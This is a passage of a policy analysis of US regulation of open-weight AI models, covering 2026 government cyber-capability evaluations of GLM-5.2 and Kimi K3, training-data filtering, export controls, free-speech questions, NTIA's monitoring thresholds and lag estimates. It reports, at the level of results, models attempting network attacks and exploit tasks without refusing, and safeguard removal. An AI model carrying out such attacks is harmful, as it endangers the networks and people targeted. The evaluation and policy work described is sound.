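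The evidence on cyberattacks has changed much more. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks and stated no malicious purpose. CAISI did not test versions with the safeguards removed, so its results understate how easily people could misuse the model.

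In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before its maker, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests, one of which used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

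The other test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two most successful closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the model could defeat a well-run security team.

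Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar trend on different tasks in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every model the company had publicly evaluated scored zero. Closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 solved its first a few months later.

Moonshot then tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from the training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal made the release less dangerous, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%.

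In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) pointed out on 26 October that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. Publication would also let outsiders try to restore what Moonshot had removed, and there is little evidence on how hard that would be. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology-related data it used for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biological abilities. They thought this might mean both that filtering had achieved little and that an attacker would gain little by adding the data back.

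None of these tests measured actual attacks or compared risks with benefits, so they do not show that the risks substantially outweigh the benefits. But the claim NTIA could make in 2024, that open models might merely continue a long trend towards easier hacking tools, is harder to make about a freely available model that can sometimes complete a 20-hour network attack without human help.

### What restrictions would cost and whether they would work

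NTIA's argument about the drawbacks of restrictions applied most strongly to broad ones. Researchers without their own large models need access to weights to study how models work internally, find biases and test safeguards. NTIA conceded that restricting only a few classes of models might have smaller drawbacks. Giving vetted researchers access would also allow some of this work to continue.

NTIA's case about competition was more mixed. Open weights let small companies build products cheaply, but NTIA doubted that they would do much to increase competition among developers of the most advanced models, because few companies can afford the computing power to train them. It also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it was.

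In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, the chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter opposing the limits. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that most of the industry opposed the idea, and that OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days of its publication but Anthropic did not. Companies have commercial reasons to support or oppose limits, so the signatures are weak evidence about the public interest.

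NTIA also argued that risks would persist whatever the United States did if other countries allowed the release of similar models. This argument was less persuasive in 2024 than it later became. NTIA wrote in the same report that many US open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, and that foreign developers had already built on Llama 2. A US restriction then might have slowed some of those developers, at least for a while.

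By 2026 the leading open models were Chinese. A July 2026 article in Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024. In 2026 they accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and Kimi K3 then beat it on hacking tests. A law that covered only American developers would not have prevented the release of either model.

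Export controls have the same weakness. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a Commerce Department rule from January 2025 that covered the weights of powerful closed models but exempted open ones. The practical reason, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain weights after publication.

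Closed models are much easier to control. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Khawam thinks export controls can still help with open models if officials apply them at the right points, which for American weights would have to be before publication.

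The government could instead regulate the use of foreign models at home. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes common standards for all models, open or closed, American or foreign, covering issues such as hidden backdoors and resistance to jailbreaks. These standards might protect businesses from unreliable models, but they would do little to stop criminals who download a model to attack those businesses.

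Restrictions on publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment. NTIA mentioned this objection but left the legal analysis to others. During NTIA's inquiry, Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights, unlike source code, work mainly as instructions for machines. Another Lawfare article argues that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech". If they are, courts would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

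Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, treating AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. Two articles from autumn 2026 suggest the question is still unsettled. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to federal regulation after a series of Supreme Court rulings. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

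Whether courts treat weights as speech or as machine instructions affects the dispute about the burden of proof. If courts treated them as speech, Congress could not simply require developers to prove that a model was safe. The government would have to justify the restriction, much as NTIA proposed, and would need good evidence. Congress would have more freedom to put the burden on developers if courts treated weights as machine instructions.

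### Whether the government could act later

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the government can still act on it. NTIA conceded that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restricting weights "might arise only after" someone had released models with the dangerous capabilities. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

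NTIA's argument can still hold despite these admissions, but it depends on where a dangerous capability first appears and how well closed models are tested. If the capability appears first in a closed model, officials may have some time before open models catch up, a period NTIA called the policymaking runway. If it appears first in an open model, or if nobody tests the closed one properly, officials can restrict only later models. By then a restriction may prevent very little, as the moving baseline illustrates.

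Events in 2026 fit both possibilities. Closed models demonstrated serious hacking abilities before open ones did, so there was a warning. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, only four days before the weights were due. It found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Neither government had the power to stop a company in Beijing from publishing the weights.

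## Monitoring and the option to restrict later

The government can restrict a dangerous model in time only if someone notices the danger before the weights are public. NTIA proposed collecting evidence about models, comparing it with thresholds, and acting if the evidence crosses them.

### The three steps

In the first step, NTIA wanted the government to standardise audits of AI models and encourage developers to undergo them, or require it where the law allowed. Officials would define which models needed testing before their developers published the weights. The government would do its own research and pay for outside work, for example on ways to reduce the risks of open models.

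Officials would use the evidence to maintain a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more indicators, a threshold for each, and a list of possible responses. An indicator could be technical, such as how well an AI agent can act on the outside world. It could also be social, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone can buy a material needed for a weapon.

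Because nobody can recall published weights, NTIA particularly emphasized leading indicators, which are signs that open-weight models may soon gain a capability. Closed models can provide these signs because the most capable models have usually been closed, with open ones catching up some months later. If a closed model can break into company networks, officials can expect a downloadable model to do the same before long.

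The warning is only reliable if testers measure what the closed model can do without its safeguards, since users will be able to remove the open model's safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI did this in their tests of hacking ability, switching off the outer safeguards of the US closed models they compared with Kimi K3. In biology, there may be no closed model to test. NTIA thought Evo, an advanced tool for working with DNA, RNA and proteins, met most of the definition of a dual-use foundation model, and Evo's developers published its weights themselves.

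In the second step, officials would judge whether the marginal risk in a particular field justified action. NTIA considered parameter counts and training computation useful as a first filter but expected any threshold based on them to go out of date, as the order's size criterion already had. It listed eight other factors: the model's training data, its design and training methods, the range of tasks it can do, its known harmful uses, how widely people use it, whether it can do things nobody trained it to do, its scores on particular tasks, and the kinds of information it handles, such as images or genetic sequences. NTIA did not rank these factors, but the scores are probably the most useful because they measure abilities directly, while most of the others are only indirect evidence.

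The third step was for the government to act once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. The strictest option was to keep a model from the public, including as a hosted service. The government could also allow hosted use but forbid publication of the weights, give vetted researchers structured access, or require sites like Hugging Face to keep restricted weights off their platforms. NTIA mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible legal grounds but did not examine either in detail.

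NTIA expected that measures other than restricting model weights would often work better. The government could restrict the sale of dangerous materials, limit access to datasets about weapons, or encourage better filters for phishing emails. It could also press online platforms to remove abusive content, as Congress later did in the Take It Down Act.

### The decision grid

In an appendix, NTIA worked through the risk that AI would let more people build a weapon, making it more likely that someone in the United States would build and use one. It used two indicators: the expertise a person needs to make the weapon with a model's help, and where that person can get the materials.

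Besides doing nothing, the government had three possible responses. It could restrict certain classes of models by limiting both open weights and access to closed models. It could restrict certain materials. Or it could control how customers fine-tune closed models on sensitive data, such as biological data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
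|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

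If tests show that someone with a relevant master's degree could make a weapon with a model's help and materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either models or materials. If making the weapon would require a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government should do nothing.

Restrictions on materials and restrictions on models can partly replace each other. If the government regulated the materials heavily in the master's degree case, the entry would change to "do nothing", and the models could stay public. But if a later model enabled a hobbyist to make the weapon, heavy regulation of materials would no longer be enough, and restricting models would be the only option left. NTIA never listed restricting models in the doctorate column. It did not explain why, but presumably few people have the right doctorate and some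 of them could make the weapon without AI.

NTIA offered the grid as an illustration of how officials might decide and left the actual thresholds to experts in the responsible agencies. Even in the example, an agency could choose none of the options in an entry. The report therefore set no binding threshold for weapons or any other risk.

The grid also fits poorly with NTIA's own test of marginal risk. A model that enables someone with a master's degree to build a weapon gets the same entry whether that person would otherwise have needed a doctorate or could have built it with a search engine, even though the marginal risk is large in the first case and almost zero in the second. NTIA wanted experts to consider the "additional assistance" a model provides, but neither indicator records it. Officials could fix this by filling in the grid once without AI, once with existing models, and once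 with the new model.

The current grid avoids the problem of the moving baseline. If twenty small releases together lowered the expertise needed from a doctorate to a bachelor's degree, the grid would show the change.

### How long the runway is

The policymaking runway is the lag between a capability's arrival in leading closed models and its arrival in open-weight ones. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two months to about ten, largely because they measure different things.

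The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly longer lag for the period since January 2026.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. In August, the UK's institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). For an official worried about cyberattacks, these figures are more relevant than an average over all abilities.

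CAISI, the government's testing centre, uses a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty δ is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it is 50% when the two are equal. On the scale CAISI publishes, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 800 points and Claude Opus 4.6 999 points. Opus should therefore solve about three in four of the questions that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

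CAISI put the lag at eight months because DeepSeek's model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out about that much earlier. Strictly, this is a gap between Chinese and American models, not between open and closed ones. The lag looked like only two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public.

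The measured lag of open models seems to depend heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The lag may be smaller on public tests because developers prepare their models for them, or because the questions end up in the training data.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate. It measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on an index of many benchmarks and the day the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag was 93 days if counted to 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release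 on 1 December. The lag at release is closer to NTIA's definition because it measures how long officials had before the capability became downloadable.

Open-weight models were already close behind closed ones when NTIA published its report. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B a week earlier, and by Raschka's measure it trailed the leading closed model by 71 days. US policymakers nevertheless took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind the US, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

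For a restriction to work, the time needed to detect a capability and decide what to do must be shorter than the lag. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after the weights came out, which gives a rough idea of how long testing takes. Suppose that officials test a new closed model equally fast and then need 90 days to decide on a restriction and put it into force, for a total of 112 days. Counting a month as 30 days, the estimates leave very different margins:

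| Estimate | Lag | Time left after 112 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | None (48 days late) |
| Edwards and Emberson, all abilities | 4 months | 8 days |
| Barry, hacking | 6–7 months | 68–98 days |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 128 days |

Ninety days would be fast for a government, since President Biden's order allowed 270 days just to write a report. Faster testing would help only a little. In a report that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has asked the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major model's release. Testing in three days would reduce the total to 93 days, which is still longer than the 64-day lag.

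The decision takes most of the time, which is the best argument for NTIA's portfolio. If officials had already agreed on a threshold and a response, they might need only 14 days to confirm that a model had crossed the threshold and to act. Testing and deciding would then take 36 days, 28 fewer than even the shortest lag. Officials should plan for a short lag anyway, because four months is an average and some models arrive sooner.

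### What the government built

Much of NTIA's recommendation was for the government to build the capacity to monitor and respond, which it still lacked. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than six months after the report came out. The recommendations had never been binding, and the administration they were written for had left office.

The new administration reached a similar position on releases. In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left developers to decide whether to release weights. It valued these models for their benefits to start-ups and researchers, and as a way for American technology to become a worldwide standard. It also assigned NTIA to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models, but it did not adopt NTIA's scheme of indicators and thresholds.

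Federal testing did continue. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute before NTIA finished its report, and NTIA cited the institute's plans to test leading models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses it. CAISI has since evaluated Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's in 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and the three from 2026 already mentioned.

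These evaluations are the closest to the monitoring NTIA wanted, though they continue a programme that began without NTIA. They compare open models with closed ones, repeat the comparison as new models appear and estimate how far the open models lag behind. But CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 do not specify a level of ability at which the government should act. CAISI also compared the price of DeepSeek's model with an American model's, which helps in judging competition but is of little use in judging danger.

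Better measures of marginal risk are still in preparation. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond the tools they already have. The comment deadline falls more than two and a half years after NTIA asked for such evidence.

In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". NTIA had also suggested tracking how widely people adopt a system, but the committee's main concern was dependence on China, so its recommendations resemble NTIA's more than they follow from them.

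### Federal policy and the bills of late 2026

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2026). Participation is voluntary for developers. The framework that officials presented to companies in August covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts American open-weight models, according to the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the news site Guancha (2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

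Testing closed models early fits NTIA's idea of leading indicators, whether or not the report inspired it. Thirty days of early access would extend a 64-day lag to 94 days. But the exemption leaves out the pre-release tests NTIA wanted for some open models. Xinhua reported that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped, but the weights of the model that made the jump might already be public by then.

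The administration has also considered measures that would not restrict publication. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), Axios reported in July that officials were weighing cybersecurity warnings about Chinese models and limits on government purchases of them. NTIA had also wanted options other than restricting weights, but these measures would target American users of Chinese models, not attackers.

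Oversight of the leading developers had become stricter by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, unveiled in October, gave them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is unclear whether the deadline applies to companies that publish their weights.

Hashim and colleagues also compare three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

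- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations would check the models.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but an advanced model would need approval before release.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

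For open weights, the power to block a release is the most important feature because it could apply before publication, while a restriction can still work. It would give the government the legal means to use the option NTIA wanted to keep open. Its effect would depend on which models the final laws cover. If they cover only the most capable ones, Amazon's Ergo might be excluded because it trails the leading closed models by about six months. None of the three could prevent publication in China.

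The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could especially burden open-weight developers, who cannot control what altered copies of their models do. The burden would depend largely on whether courts counted an altered copy as the original developer's model.

The Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models. Most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which is more than twice CAISI's estimate of the lag and about eight times Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Several generations of open models could therefore come out before the government's evaluators had the power to test them.

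Businesses have continued to press for openness. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A slow or broad licensing system would threaten more of those savings than a power to block a few exceptionally dangerous models.
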